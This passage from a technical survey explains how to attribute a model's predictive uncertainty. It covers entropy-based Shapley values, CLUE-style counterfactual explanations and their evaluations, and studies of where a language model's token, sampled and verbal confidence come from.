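| KL divergence | How close the prediction from $S$ comes to the prediction from all features | $\mathrm{KL}(p_x\Vert p_\varnothing)$ | 0.792, 0.208 | −0.104, 0.104 |
| Cross-entropy | How well the prediction from $S$ describes outcomes that follow the full prediction | The same | The same | The same |
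| Information gain | How little doubt remains | $H(Y)-H(Y\mid x)$ | 0.594, 0.406 | 0.094, −0.094 |
| Entropy | How much doubt remains | $H(Y\mid x)-H(Y)$ | −0.594, −0.406 | −0.094, 0.094 |

At $x=1,z=0$, $X$ receives a positive attribution under information gain and a negative one under the KL divergence. Learning $x=1$ makes the outcome seem more predictable, but it also moves the prediction to 0.75, away from the 0.5 predicted from all the features. Entropy measures how confident a prediction is, even if the remaining features would undo that confidence, while the KL divergence measures how much closer the prediction gets to the full prediction. The KL divergence also responds to features that only shift the mean, so entropy is the better choice for explaining uncertainty alone.

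### What a share of zero means

Watson and colleagues prove that, for these four value functions, $Y$ is independent of a feature given the features in $S$ if and only if adding that feature to $S$ leaves the value unchanged for every input. For the expected prediction, independence still implies no change, but the converse fails because a feature that affects only the spread of the outcome also leaves the value unchanged.

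The coins illustrate the theorem. Adding $Z$ to the empty set never changes the entropy, and $Y$ is independent of $Z$ when $X$ is unknown. Adding $Z$ to $X$ does change the entropy, so $Y$ depends on $Z$ given $X$.

The theorem covers all inputs together and one subset of features at a time, whereas a Shapley value is computed for one input and averages over subsets. Both differences weaken what we can conclude from a zero. For example, X adds nothing once we know that $z=0$, because a separate coin determines $Y$, but it determines $Y$ completely once we know that $z=1$. A zero contribution at one input may therefore hold only for that input.

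A zero share may also be a coincidence. Suppose the only feature is a fair coin $X$, and the chance of $Y=1$ is 0.6 when $X$ is 1 and 0.2 when $X$ is 0. Before learning $X$, the chance is 0.4. Learning $x=1$ raises it to 0.6, which has the same entropy, 0.971 bits, so the share of $X$ is exactly zero even though the prediction has flipped. For $x=0$ the share is −0.249 bits. Watson and colleagues prove that dependent variables contribute zero only when probabilities cancel exactly, and that such probabilities form a set of measure zero, so probabilities drawn at random would not cancel this way. They also caution that near-cancellations may be quite common in finite data.

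Averaging over subsets can cause further cancellation. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, stress that although the relevant Shapley axiom gives zero to a feature that never contributes, a feature with a value of zero may have contributed positively to some subsets and negatively to others. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, explain that the separate terms of the Shapley sum contain the information about conditional independence, and that adding them up loses it.

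A nonzero share does not show that a feature is needed either. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, $X_1$ influences $X_2$, which influences $X_3$, which influences $Y$. $X_1$ adds nothing to the prediction once $X_3$ is known, but it helps when $X_3$ is missing, so it receives a share of the predictive performance.

Positive and negative contributions cannot cancel if the value function averages over every value a contributor could take. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) uses such a function for ambiguous phrases in a prompt. The value of a set of phrases is the mutual information between their clarifications and the output, which is the average reduction in the output's entropy from learning the clarifications. Adding a phrase never lowers this value, so a share of zero implies that the phrase contributes nothing to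 any set. However, the shares cannot show that a particular clarification would raise the entropy.

### Averaging entropies

Calculating $v_H$ requires the distribution of $Y$ for every subset of known features, and an ordinary model supplies only the distribution given all of them. In their experiments, Watson and colleagues therefore use a different value function,

$$v_{H^*}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(Y\mid X)\,\big|\,X_S=x_S\bigr],$$

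where $X$ now stands for all the features. It fills in the missing features in many ways, takes the entropy of each resulting prediction, and averages the entropies. $v_H$ averages the predictions first and then takes the entropy. The gap $v_H-v_{H^*}$ is the average KL divergence between the completed predictions and their mixture. It is never negative, and it grows with how much the missing features would reveal about $Y$.

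In the coin example, the averaged prediction with nothing known is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy is only 0.5 bits, because a person who knew both coins would face 0 bits half the time and 1 bit the other half. Learning $X$ leaves this average at 0.5, while learning $Z$ moves it to 0 if $z=1$ and to 1 if $z=0$. When $x=1$, the share for $X$ is therefore 0 in both cases, and the share for $Z$ is −0.5 if $z=1$ and +0.5 if $z=0$. The shares add up to $H(Y\mid x)$ minus the average entropy over all inputs.

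$X$ now gets zero for every input, although it determines $Y$ half the time. The independence theorem fails for $v_{H^*}$, which Watson and colleagues leave out of the theorem's list. This is a gap between their theory and their experiments. The averaged version is still useful because it compares an input's final uncertainty with that of a typical input, and only $Z$ is relevant to that comparison.

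*EXPOSURE* (Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) estimates both parts for variance instead of entropy. It explains the variance of an agent's future reward in reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from rewards which actions to take. One part comes from the hidden features and disappears when all of them are visible. The other is the average variance that would remain, as in $v_{H^*}$. Revealing a feature cannot reduce this remaining variance, but it can show how large it is, for example very small when a board game is nearly decided.

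They trained one network on observations with random features hidden and compared its Shapley values for noughts and crosses with exact ones from a search of the whole game tree. Against a random opponent, the rank correlation was 0.69 for the remaining variance and 0.64 for the hidden-feature part. Against an opponent whose rate of random moves fell to 5% during training, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.42. A more common approach, which fits a second network to imitate the agent when features are missing, reached only 0.59 and 0.18 against the same opponent. The hidden-feature part, which averaging leaves out, seems harder to estimate, at least against a strong opponent.

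### From the formula to a trained model

The practical method replaces the true distribution with an uncertainty estimator $h$, a function that returns one number for a complete input. For a numerical outcome, $h$ can be a model of the variance. For a classifier, it can be the entropy of the predicted probabilities, or the aleatoric or epistemic part of an ensemble's entropy. To find the value of a subset of features, the method keeps the input's values for those features, draws the other features from a reference distribution, and averages $h$ over the completed inputs.

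Sampling keeps the number of subsets manageable. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, and there are far fewer very small and very large subsets than medium-sized ones. With 40 features, each feature can join subsets of 0 to 39 others. Subsets with at most 9 or at least 30 members carry half the weight but make up just over 0.1% of the total. Reaching 90% of the weight takes just over half of all subsets, so further accuracy requires far more computation. Watson and colleagues also draw subsets in pairs, which reduces the random error.

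To learn whether a feature matters in general, they use a conformal test, which bounds a new value by ranking held-out ones. They fit the model on half of the data, calculate the feature's share for every input in the other half, sort the shares, and cut off both ends of the list. With 999 held-out inputs and a 90% target, the interval runs from the 50th smallest share to the 950th. The share for a new input from the same distribution falls inside this interval with 90% probability, whatever the model. The guarantee holds on average over inputs and no longer applies if the distribution changes.

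Watson and colleagues checked the test on their ten-feature simulation, where only the first five features affect the variance. Over 50 repetitions, the intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.4% of new shares. For the variance model, the interval ran from −0.477 to 1.025 for the relevant feature $X_4$ and from −0.041 to 0.057 for the irrelevant feature $X_6$.

Both intervals contain zero, as do those of the other eight features, because even an important feature raises the variance for some inputs and lowers it for others. The width of the intervals clearly separated relevant features from irrelevant ones. The widest interval for an irrelevant feature was 0.18, and the narrowest for a relevant one was 0.53. But the theorem gives no threshold for calling an interval narrow, and Watson and colleagues say that a narrow interval is not sufficient evidence that a feature is uninformative.

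### The experiments

Watson and colleagues tested the method on covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs, using four small classification datasets: BreastCancer, Diabetes, Ionosphere and Sonar. They trained 50 boosted trees on 80% of each dataset, added a little random noise to one randomly chosen feature in the other 20%, and calculated the entropy shares before and after. The altered features received large positive or negative shares, even though the noise rarely pushed their values outside the range of the training data. They report only plots, with no detection rate or comparison with ordinary Shapley values, so the experiment shows that the shares respond to a shift but not how reliably they would detect one.

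The feature selection experiment reuses the ten-feature simulation. In a further version, Watson and colleagues used 5,000 training examples, deleted up to half of all feature values at random, and ranked the features by their shares. With half the values missing, the area under the ROC curve was 0.682. This is the probability that a relevant feature ranks above an irrelevant one, and guessing would give 0.5. They describe the ranking as reliable in all trials, which seems too strong because nearly a third of such pairs are in the wrong order.

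Watson and colleagues present this as relevant to deciding which missing values to collect, but they never collected any and retrained the model. They also argue that in active learning, where a program chooses the examples that people should label next, the program would pick the high-entropy inputs from the covariate shift experiment, and that the shares would explain its choice. They did not run a labelling loop, so it remains unknown whether the shares are a better guide to what to label than the entropy itself.

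The image and text examples are illustrations. For networks that distinguish pairs of similar digits, the upper loop of a 9 reduced epistemic uncertainty, and the odd angle of an 8 increased it. In a film review, the model's uncertainty was attributed mainly to a sentence that said the film was not great cinema but praised it as entertaining. With only two classes, the features' shares of entropy closely tracked their ordinary Shapley values, since both depend on a single probability.

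### Correlated features, computation and the estimator

When features are correlated, the shares depend heavily on how the method fills in missing values. Suppose that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and that the logarithm of the outcome's variance equals $X_1$. With natural logarithms, the entropy is a constant plus $x_1/2$. For an input with $x_1=x_2=1$, filling in each feature independently gives $X_1$ a share of 0.5 and $X_2$ a share of 0. If the method accounts for the correlation, knowing $x_2=1$ raises the expected $X_1$ to 0.5, and the shares become 0.375 and 0.125.

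*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the same kind of example for ordinary predictions. Filling in missing features independently shows which features the model uses, but it can give the model impossible inputs. Filling them in according to their correlations shows which features carry information, including ones that the model ignores. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) suggests that most software uses the independent version because the correlated version takes so much computation.

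Watson and colleagues leave the choice of sampler to the user, but they compared several on four correlated normal features whose exact shares they could calculate. No sampler was best throughout. Most gave estimates that approached the exact shares as the amount of data grew, and samplers that modelled the correlation did better when it was strong.

The full calculation is large even for small problems. Ten features have 1,024 subsets. With 100 fill-ins for each subset and 50 dropout passes for each fill-in, explaining one input takes about 5 million passes through the network. Sampling reduces this number but adds random error, and Schiller and colleagues found near-random feature rankings when they combined sampled Shapley values with the covariance method.

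The estimator is probably the least reliable part of the method, because the shares explain $h$ and any errors in $h$ carry over to them. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2025) evaluated many entropy-based measures and found that measures of epistemic uncertainty have limitations on inputs from outside the training distribution, which are the inputs that matter in covariate shift.

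*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) avoids entropy by calculating Shapley values for the width and the two ends of a conformal prediction interval, a range built to contain the outcome with a chosen probability. The interval is easier to interpret than a number of bits, though its width alone gives less information about the shape of the distribution.

### Several outcomes at once

A forecast often covers several outcomes, such as electricity demand in each of the next 24 hours. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) extends $v_{H^*}$ to this case with three value functions. The first uses the entropy of each outcome separately, the second uses the entropy of each outcome given the earlier ones, and the third uses the joint entropy of all the outcomes. A feature's share under the third function equals the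 sum of its shares for each outcome under the second, so the forecaster can see at which hours the feature matters.

Analysing each outcome separately can completely miss a feature that controls only the correlation between outcomes, because such a feature leaves each outcome's own entropy unchanged. The correlation does change their joint entropy. If two normal outcomes have a correlation of 0.92, their joint entropy is 1.35 bits lower than if they were independent, because each closely predicts the other. Koenen and colleagues built such a feature into a simulation with four outcomes. It received a share of zero from the separate entropies, but the largest negative share once earlier outcomes were taken as known. To measure a feature's contribution to the dependence between outcomes, they subtract its share of the joint entropy from the sum of its shares of the separate entropies.

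DeepAR, which predicts one step at a time, and Chronos, a large model that forecasts series it was not trained on, had similar errors on real electricity data. But dependence between hours made up a much larger part of the attributions for Chronos. The size of this difference is uncertain, because two ways of estimating the entropies from sampled forecasts agreed closely for DeepAR but diverged substantially for Chronos.

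## Changing an input until the model becomes certain

An attribution can show that a feature raises the uncertainty without showing what value would lower it. *Getting a CLUE* (Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues, 2020) introduces Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (CLUE), a method that looks for the smallest plausible change to an input that would make the model certain. For a handwritten digit that could be a 4 or a 9, the result might be the same digit with its top clearly closed.

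Antorán and colleagues recommend ordinary explanations for confident predictions and CLUE for uncertain ones. An uncertain prediction may well be wrong and may depend heavily on chance factors such as the network's random starting parameters, so explaining the prediction itself is less useful.

### The search

CLUE needs two networks. One is the model to be explained, usually a Bayesian neural network, though any model works if its uncertainty has a gradient. The other is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that learns what realistic inputs look like. Its encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an input. For MNIST digits, the encoder compresses 784 pixels into 20 numbers.

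Given an uncertain input $x_0$, the method has four steps:

1. It encodes $x_0$ to get a starting code $z$.
2. It decodes $z$ into an input $\mu(z)$, then calculates the model's uncertainty about that input and its distance from $x_0$.
3. It moves $z$ a little in the direction that most reduces the sum of the two, and goes back to step 2. It stops after 35 rounds, or sooner if progress stalls.
4. It decodes the final code and displays the difference from $x_0$.

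The quantity it minimises is

$$\mathcal L(z)=\mathcal H\bigl(\mu(z)\bigr)+\lambda_x\lVert\mu(z)-x_0\rVert_1+\lambda_y\,d_y .$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the entropy or standard deviation of the model's prediction. Without the first term, the search would only try to reproduce $x_0$. The second term sums the absolute changes in the features, which keeps the result close to $x_0$ and favours changing only a few features. Without it, the search could turn an unclear 8 into a perfect 1. The third term penalises a change in the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues set $\lambda_y$ to 0 in their main experiments, so the model may assign the new input to a different class.

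The decoder keeps the result plausible. To show what happens without one, Antorán and colleagues take a single step in pixel space along the gradient that lowers the entropy. The model becomes confident, but the digit is covered in noise, including changes to pixels that are always black in the data. Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect on a network, and the gradient does not favour changes that look like handwriting.

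The two small models from earlier, which predict $x_1+x_2$ and $3x_1$, have the same problem. The variance of their predictions is $\frac14(2x_1-x_2)^2$, which is 0.25 at $(1,1)$. Suppose the two features are always equal in real data, so the decoder turns a code $z$ into $(z,z)$, and let $\lambda_x=0.1$. A search over all inputs ends at $(0.55,\,1)$, where the variance is only 0.0025. But no real input has unequal features, and the predictions are nearly equal there only by coincidence. CLUE minimises $z^2/4+0.2\,|z-1|$ and ends at $(0.4,\,0.4)$, where the variance is 0.04. CLUE changes the input more and reduces the variance less, but it finds an input that could exist.

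For tables, the display highlights every change to a categorical feature, but highlights a continuous feature only if it has moved by at least 15 percentile points. For images, it squares each pixel's change and keeps the sign, to make small decoder errors less visible.

### An evaluation with a known source of data

The true uncertainty of a real input is unknown, so Antorán and colleagues train a second generative model on a real dataset and treat it as the truth. They train a new Bayesian network and a new VAE on artificial examples from this model, then explain the network's uncertain predictions on further artificial examples. They use the second generative model to calculate the true uncertainty of each counterfactual, which should not fall if a change only exploits a weakness of the network. Epistemic uncertainty has no true value outside the network, so they use the fall in the network's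 error as a substitute.

They compared CLUE with a gradient step and with U-FIDO, their adaptation of a method for explaining predictions. U-FIDO learns a probability of keeping each feature and replaces the others with the values a generative model expects given the kept ones. The score below, taken at each method's best setting, combines the uncertainty or error removed with the distance the input moved, and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst).

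| Dataset (features) | Epistemic: gradient | CLUE | U-FIDO | Aleatoric: gradient | CLUE | U-FIDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT, law students (4) | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (7) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Wine quality (11) | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Credit default (23) | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| MNIST digits (784) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.27 | 0.50 |

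CLUE and U-FIDO each win four of the ten comparisons. U-FIDO is better on both LSAT tests, and Antorán and colleagues note that its mask can leave features completely unchanged, which helps when there are few of them. CLUE's advantage is clearest on images. Antorán and colleagues also scored the methods on how realistic the counterfactuals were, instead of how far they had moved. They report that CLUE was best in eight of ten tasks, but their table shows six outright wins and one three-way tie.

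The test might favour CLUE, because the model used as the ground truth is itself a kind of VAE. Antorán and colleagues reply that U-FIDO uses a similar generative model and would benefit equally. They also repeated the comparison on real data, measuring the network's own uncertainty and the distance to the nearest training example. On MNIST, CLUE lowered the entropy by 0.63 on average and U-FIDO by 0.41, and CLUE's digits were also closer to the training data. On COMPAS, CLUE lowered the entropy by only 0.014, although the threshold for counting a prediction as uncertain was 0.2.

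### The user study

Antorán and colleagues also tested whether CLUE helps people to anticipate the model. Participants saw one record on which the model was uncertain and another on which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The test had 18 questions, half from LSAT and half from COMPAS, and four groups of ten machine-learning graduate students. The groups differed only in where the certain record came from.

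| Source of the certain record | Accuracy, all questions | Model certain about third record | Model uncertain about third record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Gradient step | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Nearly all of CLUE's advantage comes from the questions where the model was certain. Each test record tended to resemble the uncertain example shown with it, because another participant had matched the two for similarity in a pilot. The other three groups mostly answered "uncertain", so they were usually wrong when the model was certain. CLUE's certain record was built to differ from the uncertain one in only a few ways, which probably made it easier to see which differences mattered. Judging by the percentages, the model was certain in ten of the 18 questions, so always answering "certain"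 would have scored 55.6%, higher than the gradient group.

The difference is large, with p-values below 0.0001 against every other group. The statistical test assumes independent answers, but each participant gave 18 answers. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the p-values low enough for the result to hold anyway. The human-chosen examples were also at a disadvantage because they had to be real records from a limited pool, whereas CLUE could construct a suitable example.

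The task was narrow, and participants did not try to correct a prediction, decide about a defendant or find a gap in the training data. They had no expertise in law school admissions or criminal justice, and no group in the study saw feature attributions.

In a smaller study with images, Antorán and colleagues removed hundreds of 7s with a crossbar and 4s with a closed top from the MNIST training set, which made the network uncertain about such digits. Five graduate students saw labelled examples and predicted the network's certainty about new digits with 67% accuracy. Five others, who also saw CLUEs for the uncertain examples, reached 88%.

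### Several answers for one input

Searches that start from slightly different codes can end in different places. One COMPAS record describes a woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. Changing the charge to a misdemeanour and removing the conviction made the model certain enough. So did changing her sex to male and her age to between 25 and 45, with the charge and conviction unchanged. Someone who saw only the first result would get a very different impression of why the model was uncertain from someone who saw only the second.

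Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *δ-CLUE*, therefore look for a set of answers. They run the search from many starting points and confine it to a ball of radius $\delta$ around the original code:

$$\lVert z-z_0\rVert_2\le\delta .$$

Whenever a step takes the code outside the ball, the method moves it back to the surface. At the end it keeps only the inputs on which the model is certain. On the eight most uncertain MNIST test digits, larger balls gave lower uncertainty and more classes among the results, but also larger changes to the digits. One digit could be changed into either a 7 or a 9 that the model classified confidently, and showing both results conveys the ambiguity better than showing only one. With a small radius, almost all the results lay on the surface of the ball, so the radius largely determined where the search ended.

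Many of these answers were redundant. In *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021) add a reward for diversity to the objective and search for ten answers at once. This made the sets of answers more varied by almost every measure and raised average uncertainty only slightly.

The same work introduces GLAM-CLUE, which explains a whole group of inputs with one shift $\theta$ in latent space. For uncertain 4s, it learns the shift by minimising

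$$\lambda_\theta\lVert\theta\rVert_1+\frac1{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\min_{x\in X}\lVert\mu(z+\theta)-x\rVert_2^2,$$

where $Z$ contains the codes of the uncertain 4s and $X$ contains the certain 4s. The first term keeps the shift small, and the second brings each shifted digit close to some digit that the model is certain about. The model's uncertainty isn't in the formula at all. It only determines which digits belong to which group.

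Applying the shift took 0.024 seconds per digit, compared with 4.7 seconds for CLUE, after about 18 seconds of training. The model classified 98% of the shifted 4s as 4s, compared with 87% for CLUE, partly because GLAM-CLUE was given the information that the digits were 4s. The shift worked best when Ley and colleagues trained it on CLUEs, which requires running the slower method first. If some 4s are uncertain because their tops are too open and others because they are too closed, a single shift can hardly correct both. Ley and colleagues ran no new user study, but hope that the benefits found for CLUE carry over to GLAM-CLUE.

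### From a changed image to pixel scores

Schiller and colleagues place CLUE among the first methods for explaining predictive uncertainty, and note that attribution has since become the main approach. The differences CLUE displays can be read as an attribution, but the size of a change doesn't measure its effect, because a pixel can change a lot without affecting the model.

Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models*, use the counterfactual as the starting point of a path instead. They first find a code $z^0$ that decodes to a similar image of the same predicted class with almost no uncertainty. They then find the code $z$ that best reproduces the original image, and follow a straight line between the two codes. The decoder turns this line into a gradual change from one image to the other. The score of pixel $i$ is

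$$a_i=\sum_j (z_j-z_j^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial x_i}{\partial z_j}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the counterfactual to 1 at the reproduction. This multiplies each small change in the pixel by the entropy's sensitivity to that pixel at that moment, and adds up the products. A final straight path from the reproduction to the real image corrects for the decoder's errors. Since the starting image has almost no entropy, the scores add up to approximately the whole entropy of the original.

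The two small models illustrate the difference, with variance in place of entropy. On the line where the two features are equal, the variance is zero at $(0,0)$. Both features change by the same amount between there and $(1,1)$, so a display of the differences shows the same change for both. The path method gives $x_1$ a score of 0.5 and $x_2$ a score of −0.25, which add up to the variance of 0.25. These scores equal the row sums from the covariance method.

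Perez and colleagues used a blurring test like the one for UA-Backprop to compare methods, measuring the largest fall in total entropy. The percentages in the column headings show how far the blurring had gone.

| Method | Digits, 5% | Clothing, 5% | Smiles, 10% | Bags under eyes, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the generative model | 86.6% | 38.6% | 38.9% | 23.3% |
| Straight pixel path from a counterfactual | 87.2% | 43.1% | 21.5% | 17.9% |
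| Ordinary Integrated Gradients | 50.8% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 13.1% |
| CLUE's pixel differences | 28.9% | 7.6% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

For small greyscale images, a good starting image is enough without the path through the generative model. The path does help with photographs of faces, where a straight path between two images passes through unrealistic blends. CLUE scores badly throughout, as it did when Iversen and colleagues used it to find noise features. Its low scores here are partly due to the blurring test, because CLUE often suggests adding a missing stroke, and blurring an empty area cannot add one.

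### When the generative model does the work

A weak VAE can make the model certain before the search starts. It cannot reproduce unusual details, so it decodes an odd 7 as an ordinary 7, which removes the source of the uncertainty. Antorán and colleagues found this with small VAEs on MNIST. The resulting CLUEs highlighted whatever the VAE had failed to reproduce, whether or not it had made the network uncertain. Larger VAEs preserved more of the uncertainty and led to smaller changes. To check for this problem, one can measure the model's uncertainty about the plain reconstruction and attribute only the reduction after that to the search.

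A later experiment shows how much this check matters. Pohland and Tomlin (2025), in *Explaining Low Perception Model Competency with High-Competency Counterfactuals*, collected 600 low-confidence images from a simulated lunar landscape and 600 of German speed limit signs. Each image had one of six known causes of low confidence, such as noise, poor contrast or an unfamiliar object. A search in latent space, similar to CLUE, produced a high-confidence image in 98% of lunar cases and all of the speed limit cases. Passing the image through the autoencoder without any search did so in 89% of lunar cases and 75% of speed limit cases. The two methods also changed the images by almost the same amount, with perceptual distances of 0.59 for both on the lunar images, and 0.47 and 0.49 on the signs, so most of the visible change came from the reconstruction.

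The measure of confidence also favours this result, because it depends partly on how well the same autoencoder reproduces an image. The experiment does support the case against searching in pixel space, since pixel changes to the signs succeeded 98% of the time but made the images much less realistic than the originals.

Reconstructions can still be useful. If an image is noisy, a clean version next to it makes the noise obvious, and Pohland and Tomlin report that language models that accept images were much better at naming the cause when they were given a counterfactual image. But a reconstruction shows how the image differs from the training data, and the classifier may be responding to something else.

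Some difficulties remain even with a better generative model. *LeapFactual* (2025), which deals with counterfactuals that change a predicted class, points out that ordinary latent codes mix class-related features with other features, and that gradients can shrink as they pass through the networks. CLUE's search also depends on this kind of latent code and on gradients passed through networks.

### Certain but still wrong

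The objective rewards confidence and contains no information about the true answer. Antorán and colleagues found that CLUEs for COMPAS never changed the predicted class and only made the model more confident in it. If the prediction was wrong for the original person, the model makes the same prediction for the CLUE with more confidence. On MNIST, CLUEs generated with a moderate penalty for changing the prediction had a lower error rate than the original digits, but this happened on no other dataset. The path method has the same limitation by design, since its starting image must belong to the class that the model already predicts.

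Low uncertainty can still be a useful requirement for ordinary counterfactuals. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* searches for an input that gets a different prediction and requires epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to be low around that input. Low epistemic uncertainty keeps the new input close to familiar data, and low aleatoric uncertainty keeps it away from the boundary between classes.

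Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026), in *AVCG*, also point out that counterfactuals found for a single model often stop working when somebody retrains it. To address this, they optimise over a distribution of plausible models. Their counterfactuals change a prediction and are not meant to explain uncertainty. CLUE has some protection against this problem because a Bayesian network averages over many sets of parameters, 300 for the digits. However, all 300 come from one training run on one dataset, and a network trained on new data may need a different change to become certain.

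## Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Researchers use "confidence" for three quantities. Token confidence is the probability of the tokens in the answer, or a summary of those probabilities, such as entropy. Sampled confidence is the share of answers that agree when the model answers the same question repeatedly, with each token drawn at random according to its probability. Verbal confidence is the number or phrase the model produces when a user asks how sure it is.

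A model's token confidence, sampled confidence and verbal confidence can differ for the same answer. Suppose a model is asked who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. The correct answer is Rod Steiger. The model starts its answer with "Rod" with probability 0.5, "The" with probability 0.3, and "Paul" with probability 0.2. The first two openings always lead to Steiger ("The award went to Rod Steiger"), and the third leads to Paul Newman. The answer "Rod Steiger" then has a token confidence of 0.5, but its sampled confidence is about 80% because sampled answers with either of the first two openings name Steiger. The verbal confidence may well be 95%. If the model favoured Newman with the same probabilities, all three numbers would stay the same, but the answer would be wrong. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B, a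 small open model, confidently names the wrong actor.

The gap between 0.5 and 80% comes from wording. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, make the same point about translation, where probability is split among several correct wordings. They tested five ways of having two models rate the words in translations from English into five languages, and found little to no correlation between these ratings and token probability or entropy. But both kinds of confidence were poor at finding translation errors. Their average scores were between 0.10 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gets about 0.05. With this much noise, the two might not correlate even if they had a common source.

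### What token probabilities respond to

*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured token certainty in five models' answers to mathematics and science questions. Punctuation, mathematical symbols and digits had higher certainty than ordinary words, and the later pieces of a word had higher certainty than the first. If a model splits "Steiger" into "Stei" and "ger", then "ger" is nearly certain once the model has written "Stei", whether or not Steiger is the right answer. A response full of formulas can therefore have a higher average certainty than one in prose for reasons unrelated to correctness. Leaving the later pieces of words out of the average did not consistently help.

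Zhou and colleagues also separate two tasks that a single accuracy figure can combine: telling easy questions from hard ones, and telling right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers one question correctly nine times out of ten and another once out of ten, and every answer to the first gets a certainty score of 1 and every answer to the second gets 0. If we pool the twenty answers, a correct one outranks a wrong one 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But we can't use the score to pick the correct answer to either question, because all ten answers to each question have the same score. In the experiments, certainty was better at the first task than the second for every model and every measure of certainty. For GPT-OSS-20B, performance on the second task was close to chance.

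Information about difficulty appeared early in a response, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. Zhou and colleagues used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample and late certainty to weight the votes. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for a plain vote among 256 answers, so nearly all of the benefit was in generating 82% fewer tokens.

### Ambiguous phrases in the prompt

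Sampled answers can also disagree because the question has more than one meaning. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* divides this disagreement among the ambiguous phrases according to how much clarifying each one lowers the output's entropy.

The question "Is Cambridge in the same country as Boston?" is ambiguous because each name could refer to a place in England or one in Massachusetts. If the four combinations are equally likely and the model answers each correctly, half of the answers are "yes" and the entropy is 1 bit. Clarifying only one name leaves the entropy at 1 bit, since the other place could still be in either country. Clarifying both lowers it to 0, so each name has a Shapley value of 0.5 bits.

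This type of attribution explains only uncertainty that a clarification can remove. The Oscar question has one clear meaning, so if the model is uncertain about Steiger because it has not learned the fact, no phrase gets a score. Researchers have to look inside the network to find the source of that uncertainty.

### Ways of looking inside the network

For each token, a language model holds a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates it layer by layer. A mechanism called attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model calculates the next token's probabilities from the last token's activations in the final layer, so researchers know where token confidence is computed but not what causes it. Verbal confidence is also text, but the information behind it could come from any earlier token. Sampled confidence has no location in the model because it is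 a property of many runs. The closest researchers have come to locating it is predicting from the activations how often repeated answers will be right.

A linear probe predicts a quantity from the activations $h$ as $w\cdot h+b$, with weights fitted to examples. Activation steering takes the average activations on high-confidence examples, subtracts the average on low-confidence ones to get a direction $v$, and adds a multiple of it while the model is running:

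$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v .$$

The other methods replace activations or cut connections. All the methods except the probe remove or change a contributor, here a token's activations, and measure the effect on the target quantity, here the model's stated confidence.

| Method | What the researcher does | What success establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Predicts confidence from activations | The information is there to read | Whether the model uses it |
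| Steering | Pushes activations along a direction | The push changes the output | What else the direction carries |
| Swapping | Copies activations from another run | The copied activations carry what makes the outputs differ | What else came with the copy |
| Averaging out | Replaces activations with their mean | The output depends on them | Whether other tokens can compensate |
| Attention blocking | Stops one token from reading another | Information takes this route | Which other routes exist |

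Even a successful probe may be relying only on features of the question. Kazei therefore compares each probe with predictors that use only features of the prompt, such as its words and subject. For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correctness beat the best of these predictors by at most 3 percentage points, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the margin was 21 to 25 points. Activations seem to reveal much more about accuracy in some models than in others.

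### From the answer to the stated rating

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) applied all five methods to Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, using trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and then a request for a confidence rating, with a colon at the end of the request. The model might compute its confidence only at the colon, or it might do so right after the answer and store the result. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request that follows.

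Most of the evidence favours storage. Steering at the line break moved the rating up or down, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect on it. Swapping line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised the rating. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had smaller effects, so the result is unlikely to come only from disturbing the model or from copying another answer's content.

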